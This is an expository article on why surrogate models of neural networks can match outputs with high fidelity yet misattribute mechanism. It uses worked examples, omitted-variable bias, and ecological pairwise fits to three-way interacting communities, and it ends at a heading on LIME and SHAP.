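# Accurate surrogate models that misdescribe how a neural network works

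## What a surrogate model claims about a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the rules it follows. A large language model has billions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore often fit a second, much simpler model, called a surrogate model, to the network's behaviour and study that instead. The surrogate might be a weighted sum of the inputs, a short decision tree, or a copy of the network with most of its parts removed.

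A surrogate can closely match a network's outputs but give a false account of how the network produces them. The same problem arises in ecology, where Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) found in *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight* that models of species interacting in pairs can reproduce communities governed by three-way interactions while giving species the wrong roles. Whether a close match misleads people depends on what they hoped to learn from the surrogate.

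### The same network described twice

From the outside, a network is a function from inputs to outputs. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each label. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

A neural network computes its output by passing the input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The network's mechanism is this sequence of steps and how they depend on one another.

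The two descriptions come apart even in tiny cases. Take three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1, and the function

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The function r(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One network can compute f as x1 + 2·r(x2 + x3 − 1), with a single hidden unit that is active only when x2 and x3 are both 1. Another can compute it as x1 + x2 + x3 − r(x2 − x3) − r(x3 − x2), which adds the three inputs and subtracts 1 whenever x2 and x3 differ. The two networks give the same output on all eight possible inputs but compute it in different steps.

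Telling the two networks apart requires an intervention inside them. An intervention consists of setting a variable, inside or outside the system, and observing what changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component or replaces its activity with a neutral value, often zero. Ablating the hidden unit of the first network makes the output x1, whatever the other two inputs are. Ablating r(x2 − x3) in the second network changes the output only when x2 is 1 and x3 is 0, and the output is then too high by 1.

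### Surrogates, fidelity and order

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe surrogates as interpretable models designed to copy the behaviour of a machine-learning model. Fitting one takes only the model's inputs and outputs, so the network can stay a black box. The analyst then interprets the surrogate's own parts, such as the weights of a linear model. This is convenient but risky, because the analyst uses the parts of one model to explain another. Some surrogates cover a whole dataset, while others are local. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple model only to data near the input whose prediction needs explaining.

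Engineers also use the term "surrogate model" for a fast emulator of a compute-intensive calculation, such as a fluid-dynamics run, and this emulator may be just as opaque as the calculation it replaces (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*). People who study neural networks use surrogates for their simplicity.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is R squared. With h for the network, g for the surrogate and h̄ for the network's average output,

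R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − h(x))² / Σ(h(x) − h̄)²

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output. When the outputs are labels, the measure is the share of inputs on which both models give the same label. A developer of one explanation tool described both measures in a GitHub discussion (2022).

A surrogate's accuracy measures how closely it matches the network, so a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes scores well. The score also covers only the inputs used to compute it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from the much stronger condition that the surrogate and the network agree, g(x) = h(x), for every x in the domain of interest. An R squared computed from a sample is evidence of the weaker condition.

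Surrogates also differ in order, the largest number of variables that any one term combines:

- additive (order one): g = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)
- pairwise (order two): the same, plus Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)
- three-way (order three): the same again, plus Σ gᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ)

Statisticians call this expansion the functional ANOVA decomposition, and *NObSP* (2026) applies it to neural networks. The component functions of an additive model can have any shape, including steep curves and sudden jumps, but the effect of one variable cannot depend on the value of another.

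A term counts towards the order only if lower-order terms cannot replace it. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines the order of a system's governing law as the smallest number for which the law can be decomposed exactly into terms of that order or lower. For systems that change over time, the count includes the affected element, so the joint influence of two species on a third has order three. A higher-order interaction is an effect that depends jointly on three or more units and is not a sum of pairwise effects. The function f above has order two if we count only its inputs.

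Low-order surrogates often do well, but this depends on the task. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) report that low-order components often capture most of the signal in a model's output. In a companion paper on categorical data, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), they rebuilt the output of a mushroom classifier from additive terms alone with an R squared of about 1. For a transformer trained to classify poker hands, additive terms gave an R squared of 0.003. This is roughly what one would expect, since a card's worth in poker depends almost entirely on the other cards.

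### Three claims and the tests they need

A reader might draw three conclusions from a surrogate with an R squared of 0.98, but the score directly supports only the first. The first is that the surrogate predicts the network's outputs on data like that used to compute the score. The second is that the inputs with large weights in the surrogate are the ones that matter in the network, and that they combine in the same way there. The third is that the surrogate is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it describes the steps the network takes.

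*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a framework that keeps such claims apart. The title recalls a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard analyses still returned brain regions "predictive" of emotional situations. The counterpart in AI is a method that returns a plausible explanation of a network with random weights, and the paper collects published examples for most families of methods. Its remedy is to treat every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer queries about the network. The analyst declares three things: a distribution μ over queries, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far off an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its expected error,

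L(e) = E[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ], with the query q drawn from μ

Here C is the network and the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer to the query, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. An explanation is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely, given the models under consideration. In this notation, that means exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, leaving aside harmless symmetries. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

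Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which every query is for the network's output on an input from the data. Testing a claim about inputs requires queries that change one input while holding the others fixed, including combinations that the data rarely or never contain. Testing a claim about steps requires queries about the network's interior, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were held at zero. Anyone who can run the network can test a claim about inputs by running it on more kinds of input, since changing an input by hand produces another input. But no number of input-output pairs can settle a claim about steps, because the two small networks above would always produce the same pairs.

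*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a single input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation can keep A and ablate B, keep B and ablate A, or keep both, and each of these subsets of components, which researchers call circuits, reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable. Intervening on the nodes does. If A is held at 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the explanation that keeps only B outputs 0 when the input is 0. When the queries include interventions on both nodes, only the explanation that keeps both gives the right output every time.

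The levels diverge in practice when they are measured separately. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when one language model can stand in for another. They compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by the log-odds each model gave to one answer over the other. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far the log-odds moved. Between pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the predictions and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. When they deleted single words instead, the median for the effects fell to 0.168. Their surrogates are full language models, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to simple fitted surrogates, but the same tests are relevant to both.

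Part of that gap comes from pooling the questions. Two models that mostly answer correctly will have log-odds in the same two clusters, one for each answer, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were much closer, at 0.498 and 0.428. Pooling therefore inflated the prediction score, and the deletion score is steadier. Average attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, agreed at a median of 0.904 among the open models, but they predicted the effects of deletion with a median of only 0.002.

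### The example worked through

An analyst who sees only the inputs and outputs of the earlier function, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, might fit an additive surrogate to them. Because each input is 0 or 1, this surrogate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The analyst uses least squares, which picks the constant and weights that minimise the sum of squared errors.

Let the inputs be independent, each equal to 1 half of the time. The best additive fit is

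g = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1/2

It misses by exactly 1/2 on every input, too low when x2 and x3 agree and too high when they differ. The squared error is therefore 1/4 throughout. The variance of f is 1, so R squared is 0.75. A little algebra shows where the missing quarter went:

2·x2·x3 = x2 + x3 − 1/2 + 2·(x2 − 1/2)·(x3 − 1/2)

The last piece is the part of the product that no additive model can express. When the inputs are independent, a function's variance is the sum of one share per term, by a formula that *InstaSHAP* (2025) takes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Here x1, x2, x3 and the last piece contribute 1/4 each, so an additive model can explain at most 0.75 of the variance. More data will not improve the fit, because additive models lack the right term. This failure is fairly harmless, because the analyst sees the 0.75 and knows that something is missing.

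Now suppose that x2 always equals x3 in the data. The product x2·x3 is then the same number as x2, and as x3, so a pairwise term has become an additive one as far as these data go. Several additive surrogates are now exact:

| Model | R² on the data | Output at (0,1,0) | Output at (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + 2·x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| the network, f | | 0 | 0 |

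The surrogate x1 + a·x2 + (2 − a)·x3 also gets a perfect score for any number a. An analyst who found x1 + 2·x2 would conclude that x3 is irrelevant, and one who found x1 + 2·x3 would conclude that x2 is irrelevant. Neither would learn that x2 and x3 have an effect only together. This error is called misattribution, which means crediting an effect to a variable, interaction or step that does not produce it.

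The inputs (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are out of distribution, meaning that the data used for fitting contained no inputs of their kind. A test at (0,1,0) alone would eliminate every candidate except x1 + 2·x3, which might then look like a confirmed explanation. A test at (0,0,1) eliminates that one too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that adding queries can only shrink the set of exact explanations, and here the set shrinks from infinitely many to one, then to none. Since no additive candidate is left, the analyst concludes that an additive model is the wrong kind, as the independent inputs had shown immediately.

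Ferrere and colleagues, in the paper on categorical data, discuss nearly the same case. They observe that when two binary variables are always equal, crediting one or the other is an arbitrary choice that leaves every prediction unchanged. They also ran their method on the function sign(X1 − X2 + 0.5·X3) with X3 always equal to X2. The procedure tries candidate terms in a fixed order and skips any that add nothing on the data, so it gave X2 all the credit and left X3 out of the explanation, although the formula uses X3. They attribute the ambiguity to the data, not to their method, and expect it in any decomposition of this type on sparse categorical inputs. Pérez-Reche gives a physical version in which three magnetic spins, each +1 or −1, must sum to 1. Their product is always −1, so a three-way term in the energy becomes a constant.

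### Why a fit absorbs missing terms

The misattribution does not require x2 and x3 to be exactly equal. If they agree with probability p, and each still equals 1 half of the time and is independent of x1, the best additive fit is x1 + x2 + x3 − (1 − p). The weights, and therefore the misattribution, are the same for every p, but R squared rises from 0.75 at p = 0.5 to 0.93 at p = 0.9 and 0.99 at p = 0.99. The error on inputs where x2 and x3 differ is equal to p, so it grows as well. Fidelity rises only because the data contain fewer of these inputs, on which the surrogate is badly wrong.

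Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. Suppose the truth is y = b·x + c·z, and someone fits y using x alone. If z rises by s on average for each unit of x, least squares gives x the weight b + c·s. In the example, x2 has no effect of its own, so b is 0. The omitted product has the weight c = 2 and rises by 1/2 on average for each unit of x2, so the fitted weight on x2 is 0 + 2·(1/2) = 1, as above. The bias can also reverse the sign of a weight. If b were 0.5 and c were −2, with s still 1/2, an input that raises the output would get a weight of −0.5.

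Molnar and colleagues give a more everyday example, a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet. It can work well because wet ground carries information about today's weather, which the model leaves out. Its accuracy doesn't show that wetting the ground will cause rain.

Correlated inputs make this problem worse, but it also occurs when the inputs are independent. When a model leaves out a term, least squares assigns that term's effect to the included terms that vary with it in the data. A product varies with its own factors even when the factors are independent of each other, which is why x2 and x3 each received a weight of 1 in the first fit. Only the part of the missing term that varies with nothing in the model remains as error, and R squared measures only that part.

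## Pairwise models of communities with three-way interactions

Ecologists also fit simple models to complicated systems and then interpret the coefficients. They use records of each species' abundance over time to try to work out which species compete and which eat one another. They usually fit the Lotka-Volterra model, a set of equations in which each species' growth or decline depends on the abundance of the others. Its standard form has only pairwise terms, and these can absorb the effects of three-way terms left out of the model. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues examined how misleading the result can be when the data are perfect. They wrote the rules for several imaginary communities, simulated them without measurement error, and fitted pairwise models to the simulated abundances.

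### The equations and the fitting procedure

Let Nᵢ be the abundance of species i. The true and the fitted models both have the form

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ·Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the per capita growth rate, meaning growth per unit of abundance. They differ in what Fᵢ contains:

- pairwise: Fᵢ = rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼNⱼ
- with three-way terms: Fᵢ = rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼNⱼ + Σ bᵢⱼₖNⱼNₖ

The constant rᵢ is the growth rate of species i when every species is rare, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on that rate. If aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ are both negative, ecologists say the two species compete. If one is positive and the other negative, the species that gains is the predator. The coefficient bᵢⱼₖ measures a joint effect of species j and k on species i, which disappears when either j or k is absent.

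To describe how large the three-way terms are, the study uses their share of the total size of the coefficients:

θ = Σ|bᵢⱼₖ| / (Σ|aᵢⱼ| + Σ|bᵢⱼₖ|)

All three communities in the main text have θ near 0.18. The value of θ depends on the units of abundance, so this doesn't mean that three-way effects make up 18% of the dynamics. Counting in units half as large would halve every a and quarter every b, lowering θ to about 0.10 without changing the community.

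The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the three-way model and keep only the abundances after the community has reached its attractor, the pattern it settles into, such as a steady state or a repeating cycle.
2. Compute every species' per capita growth rate at each recorded moment.
3. For each species, fit a linear function of the abundances to those growth rates by least squares. Its constant and weights are the coefficients of a pairwise model.
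4. Run this pairwise model forward from the first recorded state.
5. Compare the two sets of abundances over a short period by their correlation, then compare the attractors and the coefficients.

Some of the agreement in step 5 is automatic, so the real test of the fit is whether the model reproduces the shape and timing of the fluctuations. Correlation ignores differences in level and scale, so a predicted series that is always double the true one still has a correlation of 1 with it. Average abundances also match almost automatically. Over a full cycle, the true per capita growth rates average zero because every population returns to where it began. Least squares with a free constant gives the fitted rates the same average, so the fitted linear functions are all zero at the average abundances. The pairwise model therefore has an equilibrium there, and any cycle it settles into has the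 same average abundances.

### Three simulated communities

In Systems 1 and 2, species 1 is a predator, species 2 is its prey, and species 3 competes with the prey. The true growth rates in System 2 are

F1 = −1 + 4·N2 − 1.2·N2·N3

F2 = 1 − N1 − N2 − N3

F3 = 1 − 3·N2 − N3 + 1.2·N1·N2

The products are the three-way terms. Competition between species 2 and 3 harms the predator, and predation on species 2 helps species 3. System 1 has the same equations with 2 in place of 3 and 1.1 in place of 1.2.

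The pairwise fit to System 1 is so visibly wrong that an analyst would discard it at once. The true community cycles indefinitely with all three species present. In the fitted model, species 1 and 2 die out and species 3 settles at about 1.46, although alone it would settle at 1 under the true equations. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues conclude that no pairwise model could mimic System 1, but they didn't show this, because they tried only one pairwise model, chosen to match growth rates. A model chosen to match the whole trajectory might have kept all three species alive.

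In System 2, the correlations are about 0.99 for every species, and the fitted model follows almost the same cycle as the true one. Its growth rates are

F1 = −1.06 + 0.06·N1 + 3.91·N2 − 0.09·N3

F2 = 1 − N1 − N2 − N3

F3 = 0.12 + 0.64·N1 − 1.55·N2 + 0.10·N3

In the fitted model, species 3 gains from species 1 and harms it, so it looks like a predator of the predator. The true model has no direct pairwise effect between them. The fitted signs are right when species 2 is present, because the three-way terms then make species 3 harmful to species 1 and species 1 helpful to species 3, but the fit wrongly attributes the effect to the pair alone. The fit also changes how species 3 grows by itself. Its basic growth rate drops from 1 to 0.12, and crowding slightly speeds up its growth instead of slowing it.

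System 3 has seven species. Species 1 eats species 2 and 3, species 2 eats species 4 and 5, and species 3 eats species 6 and 7. Any two species with the same predator compete, and each of the three predators has one three-way term, through which competition between its prey harms it. The correlations all exceed 0.99999. Even so, two feeding relationships come out as competition, and species that never interact directly acquire enormous effects on each other:

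| Effect on per capita growth | True model | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| species 4 on species 2, its predator | 5.5 | −7.81 |
| species 2 on species 4, its prey | −1.6 | −1.60 |
| species 6 on species 3, its predator | 5.4 | −7.26 |
| species 3 on species 6, its prey | −1.5 | −1.50 |
| species 4 on species 1 | 0 | −229.18 |
| species 5 on species 1 | 0 | 245.51 |

The fit recovers the coefficients exactly for the four species at the bottom of the food web and for species 2 in System 2, none of which have three-way terms. So with perfect data, errors occur only for the species whose three-way terms the fit leaves out.

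### Whether the coefficients would warn an analyst

Large coefficients of opposite sign, such as −229 and 246, usually result from near-collinearity, which means that some variables move together so closely that the data hardly constrain their separate effects. The published coefficients imply that species 4 and 5 both have average abundances near 0.2. Their terms therefore contribute about −42 and +49 to the per capita growth rate of species 1, which averages zero, while the three-way term missing from the fitted equation averages only about −0.35. If someone added species 5 to raise its abundance by 0.01, the fitted model would predict an immediate jump of almost 2.5 in species 1's growth rate, but in the true model that rate would not change at first.

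A careful analyst would check how strongly the abundances in System 3 depend on one another, and then refuse to interpret those coefficients. So this system is a weaker example of a hidden error than you would expect from its correlations. System 2 is a stronger example, even though its fit is less accurate. Its largest coefficient is 3.91, close to the true value of 4. Species normally limit their own growth, so the only odd signs are the positive effects of species 1 and species 3 on themselves. These effects are 0.06 and 0.10, and an analyst could easily take them for estimation errors around zero.

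Coefficients can also mislead when the model has exactly the right terms. In *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting*, Castro, Vida and colleagues (2025) simulated purely pairwise communities that settle to a steady state, added noise, and estimated the coefficients by Bayesian inference, which gives a probability distribution for each one. With noise of about 1%, the probability that at least one interaction had the wrong sign was 0.50 in their three-species example and 0.94 in the four-species one. In a five-species example with only 0.1% noise, the expected number of wrong signs was more than five among 25 coefficients. The simulated trajectories still followed the data well, so a plot of the fit did not reveal these errors.

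Castro and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the size of the model and the information in the data. A smooth curve that rises, perhaps peaks, and then levels off has about five independent features, so n species give about 5n. A pairwise model has n + n² parameters, which exceeds 5n when there are more than four species. In a noise-free test with four species, they could set six interaction coefficients to zero with hardly any loss of fit. Cycles like those in Systems 2 and 3 may contain more information than these curves, so the count doesn't apply to them directly, but the proposed remedy does. Researchers need experiments under different conditions or measurements of something new. Longer recordings of the same behaviour would not necessarily help.

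### Removing one species

The most natural new condition to test is a community with one species missing. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues warn that pairwise models may fail when someone intervenes, but they do not work through an example. The example below was calculated for this reference from the coefficients published for System 2.

Remove species 2. In the true model, both three-way terms contain N2, so they vanish with it. The equations become F1 = −1 and F3 = 1 − N3. Species 1 starves, and species 3 settles at 1. In the fitted model, species 1 also dies out, but species 3 has

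F3 = 0.12 + 0.64·N1 + 0.10·N3

Every term is positive, so species 3 grows without limit, and it grows faster as it becomes more abundant. If the fitted model starts from the true model's equilibrium abundances of about 0.41 for species 1 and 0.31 for species 3, the abundance of species 3 becomes infinite after about 12 units of time, roughly one period of the original cycle.

The other two removals, started from the same equilibrium, give a very different impression of the fit:

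| Species removed | Outcome in the true model | Outcome in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | species 2 settles at 1, species 3 dies out | the same |
| 2 | species 1 dies out, species 3 settles at 1 | species 1 dies out, species 3 grows without limit |
| 3 | species 1 settles at 0.75, species 2 at 0.25 | species 1 settles at 0.74, species 2 at 0.26 |

An experimenter who happened to remove species 1 or species 3 would trust the fitted model more and have no reason to expect the third result.

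### Why a curved law can look flat

In a pairwise model, the growth rate of a species is a linear function of the abundances, so its graph is a hyperplane, a flat surface in any number of dimensions. A three-way term bends this surface. But a community that has settled into a cycle only traces one closed curve on it. Step 3 only requires a hyperplane that passes close to that curve, and there is one in both System 2 and System 3.

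System 2 also shows where the wrong coefficients come from. Its cycle turns around an equilibrium at roughly N1 = 0.41, N2 = 0.28 and N3 = 0.31. A linear approximation to the true equations there shows that the sum 0.28·N1 + N2 + N3 returns quickly to about 0.70 after a disturbance, while the abundances go on circling. Near the equilibrium, then, N3 is about 0.70 − 0.28·N1 − N2. The product N1·N2 is about 0.28·N1 + 0.41·N2 − 0.11. Substituting both into the true equation for species 3 gives

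F3 ≈ 0.17 + 0.62·N1 − 1.51·N2

This is nearly the fitted equation. The fitted equation has no crowding term −N3 because, along the cycle, the other two abundances carry almost the same information. A little over half of the 0.62 that makes species 3 look like a predator comes from the three-way term, and the rest from species 3's effect on itself.

The fitted model is therefore accurate within the plane of the cycle and inaccurate outside it. For both models, the same approximation gives a period of about 11 time units and a nearly identical rate of spiralling outward from the equilibrium. When something pushes the community out of the plane, however, it returns at a rate of about 0.63 per time unit in the true model and only 0.26 in the fitted one. Removing species 2 is an extreme push of this kind.

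### Detecting the three-way terms

A bent surface has telltale derivatives, and ecologists have tried to use them. The Jacobian is a table of first derivatives, whose entry Jᵢⱼ records how the growth of species i, dNᵢ/dt, responds to a small change in the abundance of species j. With three species and a three-way term,

J12 = N1·(a12 + b123·N3)

In a pairwise model, J12 always has the same sign as a12. With a three-way term, it can change sign as species 3 becomes more or less common. In *Bridging parametric and nonparametric measures of species interactions unveils new insights*, Song and Saavedra (2021) proposed comparing such local effects with the constant direct ones to detect higher-order effects in data. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues agree that a change of sign is evidence of a three-way term, but point out that the absence of a change does not rule one out. In System 2, J12 is N1·(4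 − 1.2·N3), which becomes negative only if N3 exceeds 3.3. The three abundances together average 1, so that never happens.

The mixed second derivative is more reliable, because it measures how the effect of one species changes when another becomes more common. For species 1 it is

∂²(dN1/dt)/∂N2∂N3 = b123·N1

The second derivatives do not contain the pairwise coefficients. For each species, they form a table called the Hessian. A model in the study has no three-way terms exactly when all the Hessian entries involving three different species are zero.

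The study overstates the contrast with the Jacobian. Pérez-Reche notes that a three-way coefficient appears in the Jacobian as a pairwise effect that depends on the state of the system. In System 2, J12 divided by N1 is 4 − 1.2·N3, whereas in a pairwise model it would be constant. Someone with good estimates of the Jacobian at many states could therefore find the three-way term without seeing a change of sign.

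Those estimates are hard to get. To measure the mixed derivative directly, an experimenter needs the per capita growth rate of species 1 in four situations: at some baseline, with extra species 2, with extra species 3, and with both. If the effects add up, the change from adding both equals the sum of the separate changes. In System 2, adding 0.1 of each makes the combined change differ from that sum by 1.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.012, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Adding 0.5 of each raises the difference to 0.3. The cycle itself never provides these four situations, because the abundances of species 2 and 3 don't vary independently along it.

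### Communities in which pairwise models fail

An earlier simulation study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Momeni, Xie and Shou (2017), in *Lotka-Volterra pairwise modeling fails to capture diverse pairwise microbial interactions*, found that pairwise models are often badly wrong for microbes, which influence one another through chemicals they release and consume. They built detailed models that track these chemicals, then looked for equations that describe the same communities using only species abundances.

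Even with two species, the right equation depended on the chemistry. If one species releases a reusable signal that helps the other, the benefit rises with the number of producers and then levels off. If the chemical is a nutrient that the second species uses up, the benefit may instead depend on how many consumers share it. In one community where the nutrient was used up, the equation for a reusable signal, fitted to the first ten generations, wrongly predicted that the species could not coexist. The equation worked better when fitted at the steady state, but it still failed to predict which species would dominate from a different starting mix.

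In another example, one species affects a second through two reusable chemicals of different strength. Momeni and colleagues fitted the same pairwise equation to this community at two densities and got an interaction coefficient of +0.039 at low density and −0.010 at high density. The interaction therefore looked helpful at low density and harmful at high density, although the chemistry was the same.

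They also assembled three-species models from equations that worked for each pair. This succeeded for an interaction chain, in which species 1 affects species 2 through one chemical and species 2 affects species 3 through another. It failed for an interaction modification, in which species 1 releases a chemical that helps species 2, and species 3 consumes that chemical. Species 3 then harms species 2 only when species 1 is present, which is a three-way effect. Each pair behaved as its equation predicted, but the combined model incorrectly predicted which species could coexist.

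These failures are consistent with the close fits to Systems 2 and 3, because the pairwise models that failed faced harder tests. Momeni and colleagues tested whether pairwise models could predict a trio from its pairs, a community with a new starting mix, or a later period. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues fitted each model to a whole community on its attractor and then tested it on the same attractor. The removal of species 2 shows that System 2's fitted model would also have failed a harder test. Pairwise models don't always fail when conditions change, though. Momeni and colleagues expect them to work where the species themselves transmit the interaction, as when a lynx eats a hare, and consider them useful for limited predictions and for suggesting hypotheses.

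### How far the impossibility claim reaches

Calleja-Solanas and colleagues conclude that higher-order interactions "cannot, in general, be inferred from time-series data alone". Systems 2 and 3 are enough to establish this if it means that inference sometimes fails. But a few constructed communities can't show that inference usually fails, and the researchers did not draw communities at random and count how many had well-hidden three-way terms.

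The fits also used a narrow kind of time-series data. Each used a single trajectory, and only the part on the attractor, because the researchers regarded the approach to it as an artefact of the model. A community is most likely to be away from the plane of its eventual cycle during that discarded period. Time series recorded from several starting points, or after a drought or a cull, could distinguish models that coincide on one cycle.

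Calling the obstacle structural, as the paper does, has a further problem. Two models are structurally indistinguishable if they produce identical data, so that even perfectly precise measurements can't tell them apart. The pairwise models here fit the data closely but not exactly. The study's abundances and growth rates are free of noise, so an analyst who included the products N2·N3 and N1·N2 in the fit to System 2 would expect to reduce the error to zero, which the pairwise fit can't do. The study doesn't report this comparison. The limit it establishes is practical, because the remaining error may be far too small to find in real data, especially in System 3.

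Pérez-Reche says more carefully that observations alone cannot establish the mechanism without additional structural assumptions, sufficiently detailed dynamics, or interventions. One such assumption would be that the law is a polynomial of low degree. Pérez-Reche classifies the study's result as a case of "non-identifiable" interactions, a term that describes what the evidence can show. Whether a pairwise model can replace the three-way one is a separate question, which depends on what the model has to reproduce and how accurately. The fitted model for System 2 is adequate for predicting the undisturbed cycle but useless for predicting what happens without species 2.

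*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (2022) uses "mechanisms" for the process that generates the data and "behaviours" for the resulting statistical patterns, and argues that higher-order behaviour does not require a higher-order mechanism. Pérez-Reche gives the example of three magnetic spins in a triangle, coupled only in pairs so that neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. The three pairs cannot all do so at once, which creates a dependence among the three spins that differs from the sum of the pairwise dependences. Systems 2 and 3 are close to the reverse case, because their mechanism is three-way but a pairwise model can reproduce their behaviour.

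Statistics designed for groups of variables can help infer mechanism from behaviour, but they don't fully determine it. One such statistic is synergy, the information that several variables carry together but none carries alone. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports that synergy can reveal group mechanisms that simpler statistics miss, but that its strength depends in a complicated way on the balance between pairwise and group effects. Pérez-Reche adds that the signal appears only in a limited range of conditions, so failing to find it would not rule out a three-way term.

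In *Is higher-order physics different?*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) interpret the ecological result more narrowly. They write that pairwise models can reproduce abundances from "specific" higher-order dynamics, and that such fits predict well but explain badly. Sandro Meloni is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. Their illustration also matches the original only loosely. It shows two species that affect a third only jointly, and a fitted link with the opposite sign. In System 2, species 1 also gains directly from species 2, and species 3 has a negative effect on species 1 in both the true and the fitted model.

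They also describe a case in which replacing a three-way rule with pairwise ones is harmless. Take three spins, each +1 or −1, and a rule that rewards them when all three are equal. Let s1, s2 and s3 be the spins. The reward can be written as

½·(1 + s1·s2 + s2·s3 + s3·s1)

which is 2 when the spins agree and 0 otherwise. The formula holds for all eight combinations, so no experiment that sets the spins by hand could tell the two descriptions apart. The pairwise model of System 2 has no such guarantee away from its cycle.

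Villegas and Meloni argue that real evidence of a higher-order mechanism requires an intervention whose result no pairwise model with the same inputs could match. Removing species 2 does not meet this standard. It refutes the published fit, but another pairwise model might still fit the result. For example, replacing the products in System 2 with their linear approximations at the equilibrium gives a pairwise model in which species 3 settles at about 0.86 after the removal, not far from the true value of 1. Adding species 2 and 3 separately and then together is a stricter test, because it can exclude every model in which the effects of different species are additive. The difficulty is the number of experiments, since a community of seven species has 105 possible three-way coefficients of the kind in the study. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues themselves consider a full set of such experiments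 impractical. They suggest combining selected experiments with independent knowledge of the species, such as their life histories and seasonal timing.

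## Additive and pairwise surrogates of a network's outputs

Experiments that ecologists consider impractical are easy to run on a neural network, because an analyst can set its inputs in any combination. A low-order model of the network's outputs is the counterpart of a pairwise Lotka-Volterra fit, and the analyst can choose which input combinations to fit it on. That choice affects how much of the output the surrogate attributes to each input.

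### One linear model for the whole network

The simplest surrogate of this kind is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, fitted by least squares to the network's outputs across a dataset. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls the R squared of this fit the network's linearity score. Eshbaugh first checked the score on a network trained to predict x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. This function is symmetric around zero, so it has no overall slope, and the score was about 0, as expected.

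The next network predicted people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so a linear formula reproduced its outputs closely. The models did less well against the real costs:

| Model | R² against real costs |
|---|---|
| the network | 0.87 |
| linear regression fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the network outperforms plain regression because of the part of its behaviour that the surrogate leaves out. That explains why a linear model does worse than the network, but not why the surrogate does worse than plain regression, which is also linear. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same people's data, the surrogate equals the plain regression minus the best linear fit to the network's errors, so they differ only if those errors follow a linear trend. On a single dataset, a gap of 0.11 would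 mean that this trend made up most of the 0.13 of the variance that the network leaves unexplained. This seems like a lot for a trained network, so differences in the fitting or in the data used for scoring may partly explain the gap.

Either way, the result shows that a surrogate with high fidelity can miss what makes a network accurate on its task. It isn't direct evidence that the surrogate misdescribes the network's internal steps, because Eshbaugh did not compare the surrogate with anything inside the network.

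A test on Californian house prices shows how little fidelity reveals about accuracy when conditions change. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors below are root mean squares:

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
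| lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The score is almost the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate is much less accurate than the network for middle incomes and more accurate for high ones. Eshbaugh attributes the low score for low incomes to strongly nonlinear behaviour there. The score may also be low because it divides by the variance of the network's outputs within each group. If the network predicts similar prices for most low-income homes, differences of the same size between the surrogate and the network produce a lower score.

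### LIME and SHAP

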